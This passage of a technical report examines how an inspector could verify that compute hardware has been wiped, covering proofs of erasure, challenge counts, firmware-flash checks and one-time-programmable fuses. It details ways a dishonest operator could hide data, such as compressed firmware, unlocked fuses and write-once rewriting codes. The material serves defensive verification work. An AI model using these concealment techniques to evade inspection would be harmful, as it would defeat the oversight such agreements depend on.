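The drives are much slower. samdorey filled a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. After about 12 GiB, the drive had used up its fast cache and the speed fell to between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Filling the whole drive took about 1 hour 35 minutes. At that rate, 15 TB would take more than 24 hours if the prover filled the drives one at a time.

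| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hash rate of the main processor | 40.9 million per second | Measured |
| Time for a challenge and its answer | 1 ms | Assumed |
| Filling 130 GiB from one graph | 61 hours | Calculated from the hash rate |
| Filling the HBM and DRAM of a GB200 tray | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on another server |
| Filling one 1 TB drive | 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
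| Filling 15 TB of drives | More than 24 hours | Scaled up from one drive |

If the verifier required a weekly wipe, a 24-hour wipe would take up a seventh of the tray's working time, while a 43-minute wipe would take up less than half a percent. Writing to five equal drives at once could cut the 24 hours to about five, but samdorey has not yet tested this.

Streaming random data may be worth reconsidering for the volatile memory. samdorey decided against streaming because a 400 Gb/s link would need two to three hours to deliver 500 TB, the estimate for a whole rack. But most of that data is for the drives. The HBM and DRAM of a GB200 rack total 30.5 TB, which the same link could in principle deliver in about ten minutes. The prover also cannot recompute truly random data, so the condition q < γ would no longer matter. However, the verifier would need equipment that can supply random data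 at this speed and check it later, and would have to guard one more connection across the boundary.

### How many challenges the verifier needs

The verifier checks only a sample of the blocks, so a prover that has left a small part of the memory unfilled might pass by luck. The calculation is the same as for a random sample of trays. If a fraction f of the blocks is missing, the probability that c challenges reveal the gap is

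1 − (1 − f)ᶜ

If 1 GiB out of 130 GiB is missing, f is 1/130, and the verifier needs about 600 challenges to detect the gap with 99% probability. If only 1 MiB is missing, f is 1/133,120, and the verifier needs about 613,000. The table also includes a gap of 64 MiB, the size of the BMC flash chip on BCM's server board, and the corresponding figures for the volatile memory of a GB200 tray.

| Missing memory | Challenges for 130 GiB | Challenges for 1.7 TB |
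|---|---|---|
| 1 GiB | 600 | 7,300 |
| 64 MiB | 9,600 | 117,000 |
| 1 MiB | 613,000 | 7.5 million |

As a rule of thumb, c challenges leave a slack of about 4.6/c of the filled memory at 99% detection. After 600 challenges, the slack in a 130 GiB memory is about 1 GiB, sixteen times the capacity of the 64 MiB BMC flash chip, so the main memory can still hide more data than the firmware flash.

Sending more challenges is fairly quick. At 1 millisecond each, 613,000 take about ten minutes. Checking the answers takes longer because the verifier has to calculate the expected labels on its own hardware. It can skip any chunk it does not challenge, but each challenged chunk takes about 36 million hashes, or just under a second at samdorey's measured rate, so 600 challenges need about nine minutes of calculation. With 613,000 challenges, the verifier challenges practically every chunk at least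 once and has to repeat almost all of the prover's work. samdorey suggests that the verifier do these calculations during the fill or beforehand.

Repeated wipes help the verifier, because a prover that uses the same 64 MiB gap to carry data through a long training run has to get past every wipe. One wipe with 600 challenges has only a 25% chance of revealing the gap, but 16 weekly wipes, with 9,600 challenges in total, have a 99% chance. This fits the opponent Cankaya has in mind, a prover that wants to stay undetected and so must never fail a check.

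The formula assumes that one wrong or late answer counts as a failure, but an honest machine may give one too. Cankaya points out that a verifier cannot tell from a failed check whether the prover cheated or a random memory error occurred, so a cheating prover could blame a memory error. If the verifier allows one bad answer, it needs about 860 challenges instead of 600 to detect a missing 1 GiB with the same probability. The two parties should agree before the first wipe on how many errors to allow and how to investigate them.

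### What a passed proof supports

Suppose the devices inside the boundary have C bytes of memory, the fill covers S of them, and the prover answers all c challenges correctly and on time. The verifier can then conclude that at most

(C − S) + (4.6/c) × S

bytes held anything other than its own data during the challenges. A prover that had kept more would have failed with a probability of at least 99%. If the fill covers 129 GiB of a 130 GiB memory and the verifier sends 600 challenges, the result is about 2 GiB: one that the wiping program did not fill and one of sampling slack. The residual capacity of the whole system also includes the stores that the fill never reached.

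This conclusion rests on four premises, and the answers to the challenges do not establish any of them.

The verifier must know the true capacity, because the proof shows that the prover has stored at least a certain amount of data, but not how much more it could store. If a server has 140 GiB of memory and the verifier believes it has 130 GiB, the prover can pass every challenge and keep 10 GiB of old data. The verifier cannot rely on the accelerator's own report. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the usage counters on current GPUs. They propose a timing test that uses hashing to distinguish data in the GPU's own memory from data elsewhere, which takes longer to reach. Such a test might expose a prover that answers challenges about HBM from undeclared DRAM.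 However, Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as heuristic indicators, so the test cannot replace a physical inventory.

All the memory must be full at the same time. Each location also needs different data, since otherwise the prover could use one copy to answer challenges for two devices. The verifier should mix its challenges across all the processors, accelerators and drives, so that the prover cannot predict which device it can safely empty. The slow drives lengthen the process, because the HBM and DRAM have to stay full until the last drive is ready.

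The system must not have access to any other storage during the wipe, because it could keep the old data there until the wipe is over. An unnoticed cable to a nearby storage server, for example, would defeat the wipe even though all the system's answers were correct. In Cankaya's design, the verifier's side continuously monitors the perimeter, the cabling of its sensors, the people who enter, and the devices they handle. Sensors also monitor the servers for suspicious radio and acoustic signals.

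The prover must not be able to recalculate missing data before the deadline. For generated data, this requires that q < γ even on the fastest hardware the prover could use, and that the hash function has no shortcuts. The proof also depends on the verifier's clock. If the verifier extends the deadline because an honest machine keeps missing it, the verifier must recalculate q and may need a larger γ, which requires refilling the memory from a new graph.

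## Checking firmware that cannot be overwritten

An erasure proof for a server's main memory and drives does not cover its firmware flash. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft written for NIST, estimates that a system may contain tens or hundreds of small processors with their own firmware, including some in power supplies and fans. The verifier cannot leave the chips that hold this firmware full of random data, so it has to establish what they contain another way.

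### What firmware flash holds

Regenscheid divides the contents into code, critical data and non-critical data. Critical data, such as the boot order and a hard drive's table of faulty sectors, must be valid for the device to start and run securely. Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* also mentions the cryptographic keys a server uses to check updates to its start-up code. Non-critical data includes the owner's asset tag and whether the Num Lock key is on at start-up.

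A verifier must also check non-critical data, which the 2017 guidelines leave out because it does not affect security. A field that is harmless to the device can still store part of a hidden file.

Many devices also keep a recovery copy of their code in case an update fails. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* calls this validated copy a "golden" image. The copy may be on a different chip from the active code. For example, NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning* describes how to put golden images for a BlueField unit's network and Arm processors in the permanent storage of the unit's BMC.

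NVIDIA's GPUs have a small permanent store called the InfoROM. It holds the board's identity, some settings, counts of memory errors and a record of faulty memory that the GPU no longer uses. These records differ between GPUs and change as the hardware ages. Erasing them could bring faulty memory back into use.

| Contents | Same on every device of a model? | What the verifier can compare it with |
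|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes, for a given version | An agreed image |
| Recovery copy | Yes, but it may be an older version | An agreed image of that version |
| Settings | Often not | An agreed list of values |
| Serial numbers, network addresses, certificates | No | A record from an earlier inspection |
| Logs | No | Nothing, so the prover should clear them first |
| Error and memory-repair records | No | An earlier record, with limits on how much may change |
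| Unused space | Yes, if erased | The erased state, normally all ones |

An "image" here is the exact file of code and data that belongs on the chip. The parties can agree on one by recording its hash.

### Why random data is not an option

A device can often run for a while after its flash has been erased. NVIDIA's procedure for clearing the Jetson Thor module relies on this. A technician puts the module into recovery mode, another computer loads a small Linux system into the module's working memory, and the erase command runs from there. The same method could probably write the verifier's random data to the flash, and the module could then answer challenges about that data until the next restart.

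NVIDIA warns that after that, the module cannot start until the user writes the firmware back to the chip (re-flashes it). Each type of device in a rack has its own re-flashing procedure.

Even if the prover filled the flash, the verifier would still have to check it, because the prover has to write the firmware back after the last challenge and could write something else as well.

The unused part of a chip is an exception, because the device can start without it. The prover could fill this part with the verifier's data and include it in the erasure proof. But the BMC's working memory would also have to be full. On BCM's board, the BMC has 512 MB of working memory and only 64 MB of flash, so it could otherwise keep the verifier's data in working memory, answer every challenge from there and leave the flash unchanged.

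### The device's own report

The easiest check is to query each device for its firmware version, which management software can do quickly for a whole rack. This is a good way to find a tray that missed an update, but it is almost worthless against a dishonest prover, because the firmware itself returns the version number and altered firmware can return any number.

A verifier can send a random number and ask the device to hash it together with the entire contents of its flash. This prevents the device from reusing an old answer, but it doesn't prove that the flash holds only the agreed firmware. The correct contents are not secret and firmware can usually be compressed, so an altered device could store the agreed image in compressed form, unpack it while computing the hash, and use the space saved for something else.

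The erasure proof avoids this problem in main memory because nobody can compress random data. A strict time limit might expose the extra time needed to unpack compressed firmware, but the verifier would need to know precisely how fast the device can run. It is safer to treat any report that depends only on the device's own firmware as a claim by the prover.

### Signed images and secure boot

A manufacturer signs firmware by hashing the image and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the image has not changed since. In secure boot, the device performs this check every time it starts and refuses to run code without a valid signature. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that secure boot only requires the device to protect the public key from being overwritten, not to keep a secret.

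*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how an NVIDIA H100 checks its firmware. If the board has an external root of trust (a separate security chip), that chip checks the firmware of the GPU's first security processor. Read-only code inside the GPU checks the same firmware again. The security processor then checks the code for the GPU's system processor before letting it run.

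Some of this code is stored outside the GPU's flash. According to Gu and colleagues, the firmware for the system processor normally comes with the driver, which loads it through the server's main memory. To check this firmware, the verifier therefore has to examine the driver files rather than a chip on the accelerator.

If secure boot works correctly, the device runs only code that the manufacturer has approved. This leaves several gaps for a verifier looking for hidden data.

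A signature covers only the bytes that were hashed. Logs and most settings must be left out, because they change in normal use and the signature would stop matching. Unused space is often left out as well. A valid signature therefore does not show that the rest of the chip is empty.

The signature also shows who approved an image, but not when they made it or what is in it. If the prover's side holds the signing key, it could sign an image that contains last week's training results. The verifier can prevent this by agreeing on the exact image before the monitored period begins, since a file that already exists cannot contain the results of later work. A firmware update during the period could create the same problem, so the parties should either postpone updates or examine each new image before anyone installs it. An agreed hash also rules out older, validly signed versions with known flaws,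 which some devices block with anti-rollback fuses.

Secure boot can fail too. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) reports that some BMCs did not check signatures on updates, and that malware could bypass the check on others by exploiting firmware flaws. A more recent IBM bulletin describes a 2026 vulnerability in the BMC update process of IBM's Power servers that could let an administrator run arbitrary code under certain conditions. IBM rates its severity as moderate, at 6.8 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs administrator access, but the prover always has that access.

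Even when secure boot works, the verifier cannot see it happen, because a device can also start normally after the prover has switched the firmware check off.

### Attestation against reference measurements

In attestation, a device hashes pieces of its firmware and settings, signs the hashes (called measurements) with a private key, and sends them to whoever asked. Many data centre devices exchange measurements through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol.

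The Open Compute Project, which publishes designs for data centre hardware, describes how a server can check its own components this way. The server lists the devices present, collects their measurements, checks their certificates and signatures, and then accepts each device or takes remedial action. Because the server works from its own list, a device missing from that list never has to produce a measurement. The verifier should instead start from its inspected inventory.

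For the H100, Gu and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. The verifier obtains a chain of five certificates that links the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute another.
2. The verifier asks an NVIDIA online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 records. Each contains a hash of a measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
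4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for the driver and firmware versions named in the report. If a measurement does not match the permitted values, the GPU is not in the expected state.

In this procedure, the verifier is a program on the same server as the GPU. A verifier who distrusts the server's owner should instead run the comparison on its own computer outside the boundary, which is possible because the report is only signed data. The verifier should also send a fresh random number for the GPU to include in the report, so that the prover cannot submit an old report.

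Attestation is more specific than secure boot because it identifies the firmware that the device measured, but it provides no information about unmeasured regions. Gu and colleagues note that most components of NVIDIA's scheme are closed. To calculate residual capacity, a verifier would need a map from NVIDIA of the flash addresses each of the 64 records covers. Without it, all 64 hashes could match while an unknown part of the chip held something else.

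If a device measures its code as it loads, the report describes the flash at start-up, and the prover may have changed the chip since. The verifier should therefore ask for a restart and a new report after the wipe, before the system reconnects to any other storage. Simple parts such as inventory EEPROMs have no processor to sign a report, so they need a different check.

### Whose keys the verifier has to accept

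NVIDIA certifies the GPU's key, runs the revocation service, and signs both the firmware and the reference values. A cloud customer who already relies on NVIDIA's chips and mainly distrusts the cloud provider can reasonably accept this, but rival states would find it much harder to accept. Ruiloba Portilla lists untrusted suppliers as a severe security challenge for verification that relies on the chip's own features.

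Suppose China is checking an American data centre full of NVIDIA accelerators. In Cankaya's threat model, NVIDIA is on the prover's side. It could approve reference values for firmware that reports false measurements, or certify a signing key that is not inside a GPU, and China would have no cryptographic way to detect either.

If the United States is checking a Chinese data centre with the same accelerators, the manufacturer is on the verifier's side and its keys are easier to accept. But the prover has the hardware and could try to extract a signing key. Ruiloba Portilla notes that anyone who obtains this key can forge attestations. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its connections. A state with a good semiconductor laboratory might attempt such an attack.

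Baker and colleagues propose that the parties create reference values by jointly emulating a correct start-up. This solves only part of the problem. The values could replace NVIDIA's reference files, but the report would still be signed with a key that NVIDIA certified.

Attestation is still worth collecting because it takes little effort, works on every supported device at every wipe, and may reveal mistakes or careless cheating. But a verifier that does not accept the manufacturer's keys should not lower its figure for residual capacity at all because of attestation alone.

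### Re-flashing from an agreed image

The checks described so far don't change the chip's contents. Re-flashing overwrites them with an agreed image, so it can remove hidden data even if the verifier never learns it was there. Cloud providers have a practical reason to re-flash chips between customers, and a well-documented case shows what can happen when they don't.

Eclypsium, a firmware security company, tested IBM's SoftLayer cloud service, which rented out whole physical servers. The researchers chose a data centre that seemed to have only a few servers of one type, to have a good chance of getting the same machine twice. They rented a server, recorded its serial numbers and confirmed that its BMC had the latest available firmware. Then they flipped one bit in a comment inside the BMC's firmware and installed the altered image. They also added an administrator account to the BMC.

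The researchers returned the server, waited for IBM to prepare it for the next customer, and rented servers from another account until they got the same machine back. IBM's process had removed the extra administrator account but left the flipped bit, the BMC's logs and its main password in place.

The process had changed some of the BMC's settings and left its code alone, but someone who saw that the account was gone could easily have concluded that IBM had reset the BMC. A version check would not have revealed that the modified code remained, because changing a comment does not alter the version number.

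The experiment shows that the handover did not overwrite the firmware, but not how much data someone could have hidden there, since the researchers changed only one bit. They were also customers of the company that owned the server, whereas in a verification agreement the suspect is the owner, who has far more time and access.

Eclypsium notified IBM in September 2018 and published its findings in February 2019. IBM rated the problem low severity, while Eclypsium gave it 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media, IBM argued that the BMC's limited processing power and memory made such attacks difficult. Eclypsium replied that the BMC can control the whole server. The Register pointed out in *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019) that Eclypsium had a commercial interest in the subject.

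IBM changed its procedure. In a statement quoted by The Register, it said it was re-flashing every BMC with factory firmware, erasing the logs and creating new passwords before the next customer received the server. The re-flashing included BMCs that already reported up-to-date firmware. This was sensible because Eclypsium's altered BMC would have been among them. IBM said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness.

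IBM did not explain in its statement how it re-flashed the firmware. If a BMC installs its own update, altered firmware could skip the installation and report success. Using separate hardware is more reliable. Oracle's *Secure Compute* describes a protected component that restarts the server, triggers the installation of known firmware and confirms that the process is complete. Oracle does this for every server between customers. Its *First principles baking security into the cloud* says that the process covers all the firmware on the server and names malware in NVMe drives as one of the risks.

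A patent application, *Clearance Of Bare Metal Resource To Trusted State Usable In Cloud Computing*, describes one such design. A trusted part of the motherboard starts first, wipes the storage of the untrusted part and loads a known-good image. In one version, the two parts never run at the same time, so altered firmware cannot interfere.

Regenscheid's firmware guidelines for NIST, published in final form in May 2018, predate Eclypsium's report. They recommend that manufacturers protect firmware from unauthorized changes, detect corruption and restore a good copy. NIST has since drawn on them in a practical guide that also builds on a 2020 project about checking the integrity of computing devices. Both documents help an owner who wants trustworthy firmware, but neither requires the owner to prove to an outsider that a flash chip contains nothing else.

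The same difference limits what a verifier can learn from a provider's re-flashing system. Oracle can trust its protected component because it had the component made to its own specification. If Oracle were the prover, the verifier would be relying on the prover's hardware. To avoid that, the verifier would need to supply the component itself, build it jointly with the prover, or connect its own programming equipment.

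The verifier also has to know which addresses the update process overwrites. Many update tools replace the active code but preserve settings, logs and the recovery copy. Erasing the whole chip first would be more thorough, but someone would then have to restore the device's serial numbers, network addresses and certificates.

### Reading the chip with external equipment

A verifier can bypass the device's software by connecting its own reader to the flash chip. A technician switches the tray off, attaches a clip or probes to the chip's pins and copies every address. If this does not work with the chip on the board, the technician may have to remove the chip. The verifier then compares the copy with the agreed image byte by byte, including the space that should be empty.

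A 64 MB chip holds about 537 million bits, so a reader that transfers 20 million bits per second can copy it in about 27 seconds. Opening the tray, removing heat sinks and attaching the reader will usually take much longer.

It is better to read the firmware flash after the erasure proof, because the prover can temporarily hide data in a chip the verifier has already read. The verifier completes the proof, keeps the boundary isolated, cuts the power and then reads the chips. By then, any data hidden in the BMC's working memory has either disappeared or moved to non-volatile storage. If it moved to the firmware flash, the comparison will reveal it.

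Several things can still escape a byte comparison:

- Many flash chips have a small extra area outside the normal address range, often for serial numbers or security data. The reader needs separate commands for it, and the chip's data sheet gives its size.
- Some devices encrypt part of their flash with a key that is different for each device. The verifier cannot compare this part with a common image or tell it apart from hidden encrypted data, so the whole encrypted part counts as residual capacity.
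- A specially made chip could hold more than its label indicates and reveal only part of its contents to a reader. The verifier would have to open a sample of chips to find this.
- Larger BMC stores, such as the 8 GB one in Dell's XE8545, may have a controller that hides spare blocks, as in a flash drive.

The reader also needs protection. When it powers the flash chip, current can reach and start neighbouring parts of the board, which could interfere with the reading. The technician can check for this or remove the chip.

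The prover may object to external readout because flash can contain passwords, private keys and proprietary code. One solution is a comparison device that both parties inspect beforehand. It would tell the verifier only whether the contents match and, if they don't, which address ranges differ.

The verifier can read a random sample of chips at each wipe instead of every chip, because hiding a large file in firmware requires altering many of them. For example, a 70 GB model would need the unused 24 MB in each of about 2,900 chips. If the data centre has 10,000 such chips, a random sample of 14 has a 99% chance of including an altered one. The prover must not learn which chips were selected until the power is off. Sampling is much less useful against a small file that fits on one chip.

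### Replacing the chip

The verifier can also replace the flash chip with one that it has bought, tested and programmed itself. This removes the old contents from the tray, along with any extra capacity the old chip concealed. The verifier has to keep or destroy the old chip, or the prover could reinstall it later.

This is the strongest check of the chip, but a hostile verifier could supply a chip with malicious firmware or hidden circuits and use it to spy on the prover's data centre. The parties could reduce this risk by buying a large batch together, letting the prover select some chips at random for destructive testing, and programming the rest with both sides present. The firmware image would still have to match the agreed hash.

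Replacement also takes the most work. Most of these chips are soldered to the board, and each replacement risks damaging an expensive tray. Each device's identity data has to be moved to the new chip, and the verifier should inspect that data first. The method does not work for memory inside a processor package, and a new chip is trustworthy only until the prover can write to it. Regular replacement would be realistic only if manufacturers put the important chips in sockets. With current hardware, the verifier could reserve replacement for a few trays or for chips it has reason to suspect.

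### Example: a 64 MB chip

Suppose a BMC has a 64 MB flash chip and the parties have agreed on a 40 MB image. Of the other 24 MB, 1 MB holds settings and logs, and 23 MB should be empty.

If the verifier only checks the signature on the image, it can exclude 40 MB of the 64 MB chip but has to count the remaining 24 MB as residual capacity. Excluding the 40 MB assumes that the verifier can trust whatever performed the check and that the image has the agreed hash. If the BMC checked its own flash and the verifier does not trust the BMC, the verifier has to count all 64 MB.

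If the verifier reads the chip externally, it can compare the 40 MB with the agreed image and confirm that the 23 MB are in their erased state. This leaves only the 1 MB of settings and logs unchecked. The prover can make that checkable too by clearing the logs and setting every option to an agreed value before the reading.

| What the verifier relies on | Excluded | Still counts as residual capacity |
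|---|---|---|
| Version number reported by the BMC | 0 MB | 64 MB |
| Signature on one of two 20 MB copies within the image | 20 MB | 44 MB |
| Signature on the whole agreed image | 40 MB | 24 MB |
| Attestation that covers the image, with keys the verifier accepts | 40 MB | 24 MB |
| The same attestation, with keys the verifier rejects | 0 MB | 64 MB |
| Trusted re-flashing of the image area only | 40 MB | 24 MB |
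| External reading and comparison of every byte | 63 MB | 1 MB |
| The same reading, with logs cleared and settings at agreed values | 64 MB | 0 MB, apart from any extra area on the chip |

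## One-time-programmable fuses

Processors, accelerators and security chips also contain one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, which a technician cannot re-flash or replace separately from the chip. It is much smaller than firmware flash, but it keeps its contents for the life of the chip, and some of it cannot be read from outside the chip.

### How a fuse stores a bit

An electronic fuse, or eFuse, is a narrow strip of conducting material on the chip. To program it, the chip sends a strong current through the strip, which displaces or melts some of the material and raises the strip's resistance. A sensing circuit can later read an intact strip as 0 and a blown one as 1.

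Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as a thin insulating layer, often the oxide inside a transistor. A high voltage breaks through the layer and leaves a permanent conducting path, which the sensing circuit reads as a 1.

In both cases the change is physical damage that the chip cannot repair, so a bit can go from 0 to 1 but never back. Flash memory stores electric charge, which the chip can remove. OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*, part of an open design for root-of-trust chips, makes the same distinction between OTP memory and flash.

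Mask ROM, the usual form of boot ROM, holds data that the factory prints into the chip's layout with the same masks it uses for the circuits. Every chip made from those masks therefore holds the same data, and no one can program more bits later. Fuses are useful because they let the manufacturer or buyer give each chip its own values after production.

One OpenTitan design reserves 9,192 bytes of OTP memory for signed corrections to its ROM code. The ROM never changes, but the chip can run a correction instead of the faulty instructions. A verifier therefore has to check the fuses as well as the ROM to know what such a chip does at start-up.

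### What the fuses hold

Chip makers rarely publish the fuse maps of data centre accelerators. Three public maps give an idea of the scale:

- OpenTitan's *Programmer’s Guide* lists 22 partitions with a total of 16,384 bytes. The space for ROM corrections takes up 60% of this.
- CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* covers Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside a larger chip. Its fuse fields add up to 3,432 bytes.
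- NVIDIA lists 384 bytes of buyer-programmable fuses for the Jetson Orin module, slightly less than the 408 bytes of the newer Jetson Thor. Both figures leave out the fuses that NVIDIA programs at the factory.

| Contents | Purpose | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Distinguishes one chip from another | Chip identity number in Jetson Thor | 64 bytes |
| Secret key material | Lets the chip derive its other keys | Device secret seed in Caliptra | 64 bytes |
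| Public-key hashes | Determine whose firmware the chip accepts | 17 hashes in Caliptra | 816 bytes |
| Debug locks | Control access to the test interface | Hashes of eight debug keys in Caliptra | 384 bytes |
| Version counters | Block older firmware | Four counters in Caliptra | 40 bytes |
| Fields left to the chip maker | Any use | 32 fields in Caliptra | 1,024 bytes |
| Fields left to the buyer | Any use | Eight fields in Jetson Thor | 32 bytes |

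Fuses can also hold calibration and repair data. Microchip's *Fuse Partitioning* describes a chip with 544 bits (68 bytes) for the user and a separate reserved area for calibration values, settings and identifiers. Large chips often record faulty rows of on-chip memory so that spare rows can replace them. None of the three public maps includes a field for this repair data, so a verifier has to ask the manufacturer how much space it takes.

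A fuse map's size may differ from the number of physical fuses. Caliptra's reference memory can add six error-correction bits to every 16 bits of data. If every field had them, the map's 3,432 bytes would need 4,719 bytes of fuses. Chip makers can also leave some mapped bits without fuses.

Documents for the same design can disagree too. The provisioning guide lists 512 bytes for each of Caliptra's two chip-maker partitions, while CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* lists 520 bits for one and 984 bits for the other. The 520 may be meant as bytes, since 512 bytes of data plus an 8-byte lock field make 520 bytes. A verifier should get the map for the exact chip rather than rely on the one for the reference design.

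The 70 GB model from the earlier example is more than four million times the size of OpenTitan's whole map. A few kilobytes can still hold notes, a random seed or several hundred keys, and a single key may decrypt a much larger file stored elsewhere.

### Removing, adding and reading data

Fuse memory that nobody can erase may still accept new data, and the verifier may or may not be able to read its contents.

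The only way to destroy data in one-time-programmable fuses is to program more bits until the old pattern is no longer recognisable, and a lock can prevent further programming.

New data can be written to any blank fuse until it is locked. In OpenTitan, a partition becomes read-only at the first restart after its digest field, which normally holds a short fingerprint of the contents, is set to a nonzero value. Three partitions, totaling 1,160 bytes, have no such lock. One of them holds the chip's life-cycle state, such as whether it is in production use or has been returned to the manufacturer, which only a dedicated circuit can change.

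Another of the three is a 1,024-byte counter that prevents an attacker from passing off old data in external memory as current. It can advance once a day over a planned life of ten years, using two fuses per step. Software has to write to this counter throughout the chip's life, although OpenTitan states elsewhere in the guide that only the life-cycle partition changes in the field. A verifier should therefore check the map field by field instead of accepting a general statement that the fuses are locked.

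Caliptra's fuse map has 276 bytes for values that change in the field, such as version counters and lists of revoked keys, and another 1,408 bytes for programming in the production state, in which the chip does its normal work. Unless someone has locked these bytes, almost half the map may still be programmable when a data centre receives the chip.

Error correction limits how much data a prover could add to fuse words that have already been written. When the chip writes a word, it also writes check bits calculated from that word. Changing the word later would usually require changing some check bits from 1 back to 0, which fuses don't allow. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* therefore recommends leaving error correction off for counters and revocation fields, which have to gain bits over time. A prover could add a few bits of its own most easily in these fields.

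Software can read most public values stored in fuses but not most secrets. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) requires that neither start-up code nor later firmware can read the secret fuses in production. This protects well against thieves, but it also prevents the verifier from reading them.

### Reusing write-once memory

A prover can replace the value stored in a group of fuses, even though each fuse can change only once. In 1982, Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir showed how to store a two-bit value in three write-once cells and later replace it with a different two-bit value. Slides from the 2013 Flash Memory Summit present their code as the basic example of rewriting such memory.

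| Value | Cells after the first write | Cells after a second write, if the value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 | 111 |
| 01 | 100 | 011 |
| 10 | 010 | 101 |
| 11 | 001 | 110 |

Suppose the first value is 01, so the cells hold 100. To change the value to 10, the writer sets the last cell and gets 101. Every such change only turns zeros into ones. A reader can tell which column applies by counting the ones, because each pattern in the first column has at most one and each pattern in the second has at least two.

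Three cells have now carried four bits in total, two at a time. For any code of this kind, the most that t writes can carry in total is

log₂(t + 1) bits per cell

Over t writes, each cell has only t + 1 possible histories, because it either changed during one of the writes or never changed. With n cells there are (t + 1)ⁿ possible histories, so the t writes together can carry at most n × log₂(t + 1) bits of messages.

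The limit on the total information a cell can carry across all writes is 1 bit for one write, about 1.58 bits for two and 2 bits for three. For 52 weekly writes, it is about 5.73 bits. A blank 1,024-byte field could therefore carry at most about 5,900 bytes over a year, or 113 bytes a week on average.

The field still holds at most 1,024 bytes at any single wipe, so that is the amount to count toward the residual capacity. The larger total matters to a verifier who wants to know how much data a prover could pass from week to week over the whole agreement.

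### Comparing readings

A verifier that can read a fuse field does not need to erase it. The verifier can record the field at the start of a period and read it again at the end, since only later changes matter, as with a firmware image agreed in advance.

The tray should restart before each reading to reload any copy of the fuses, because the chip may return that copy instead of sensing the fuses again. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes a chip that loads some partitions into registers at power-up and uses those copies from then on. On the chip described in Microchip's *Holding Registers*, firmware can also write to the copies unless they are locked.

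The verifier then looks for three things:

- No change means that the prover added nothing to the field, provided that the reading is genuine.
- A bit that went from 0 to 1 needs an explanation, such as an agreed firmware update that raised a version counter.
- A bit that went from 1 to 0 should be impossible. It points to a replaced chip, a false reading or a faulty fuse.

The positions of the new 1s can carry information, so counting them doesn't show how much data they carry. Suppose a blank field of 8,192 bits gains ten 1s and the prover could choose where to put them. There are about 3.7 × 10³² ways to choose ten positions, so the pattern can carry about 108 bits, or 14 bytes.

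A rule about which fuses can be set next removes most of this freedom. OpenTitan's daily counter has to go through its steps in order, so a week of normal use should set the next 14 fuses and no others. The verifier can reject any other pattern.

The verifier has to rely on write locks for fields it cannot read. OpenTitan makes the digests of its secret partitions readable, but not the secrets themselves. A nonzero digest shows that the partition is locked, and the verifier can check that the digest stays the same. If an unreadable partition is still unlocked, the verifier has to count its full size.

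The result for Caliptra's reference map would look like this, with the drive-encryption seeds treated as unreadable to be safe:

| Fuse fields in Caliptra | Size | What the verifier checks | Counts as residual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed before the chip enters service | 1,748 bytes | Locks | 0 if locked |
| Open in service and readable | 756 bytes | Readings before and after | 0 if nothing changed unexpectedly |
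| Open in service and unreadable | 928 bytes | Locks | 0 if locked before the period, otherwise 928 bytes |

A zero in the last column means only that the prover could not have added data during the period; the fuses may still hold old keys.

All of this depends on accurate fuse readings, and the prover owns the chip that reports them. Even if the prover doesn't cheat, software readings can be hard to interpret. In *FSKP eFuse Burning Appears Successful but nv_fuse_read.sh Returns All Zeros*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a Jetson Thor user says that every fuse read as zero after the programming tool reported success. Either the programming or the reading could have failed, so a verifier that sees only zeros cannot conclude that the fuses are blank.

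A verifier could check independently by opening a sample of chips, but chip designers try to make this difficult. OpenTitan requires OTP memory whose contents are not visible under an optical microscope, such as antifuses, so the verifier would need more advanced laboratory methods to read it.

### Zeroization: programming every remaining bit

When a chip leaves service, the next owner must not be able to recover the keys in its secret fuses. The usual method is zeroization, in which the chip, despite the name, sets every remaining 0 fuse bit to 1. The result is the same whatever the fuses held before, and no blank bits remain for new data.

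The security company ZeroRISC added this function to OpenTitan to meet FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. ZeroRISC's *Tidying Up* explains that the standard requires the device to overwrite the secrets and their checksums, treat them as inaccessible and report when it has finished.

The procedure works one word at a time, because blowing fuses takes a lot of charge:

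1. The chip sets a marker at the end of the partition. If the power fails halfway through, the marker prevents the chip from using partly destroyed keys after the restart.
2. It programs every word in the partition, including the digest. Error correction would normally get in the way, since the check bits for a word of all ones may include zeros where the old check bits are already 1. The command therefore switches error correction off and sets the check bits to 1 as well. This also destroys the information that old check bits would give about the key.
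3. After each word, the chip returns the number of bits that are now set. Software can repeat the command if the number is too low.
4. A restart clears the copies of the old values from the registers.

Manufacturing variations prevent some fuses from ever blowing, so ZeroRISC lets the chip maker choose what fraction of the marker must be set and gives more than 90% as an example. That threshold is reasonable for a marker but too loose for testing whether data is gone. It would allow up to six bits in a 64-bit word to remain 0, which leaves about 83 million possible patterns, enough to store 26 bits of data. A verifier should agree on a much smaller allowance for defective fuses and check it across the whole partition.

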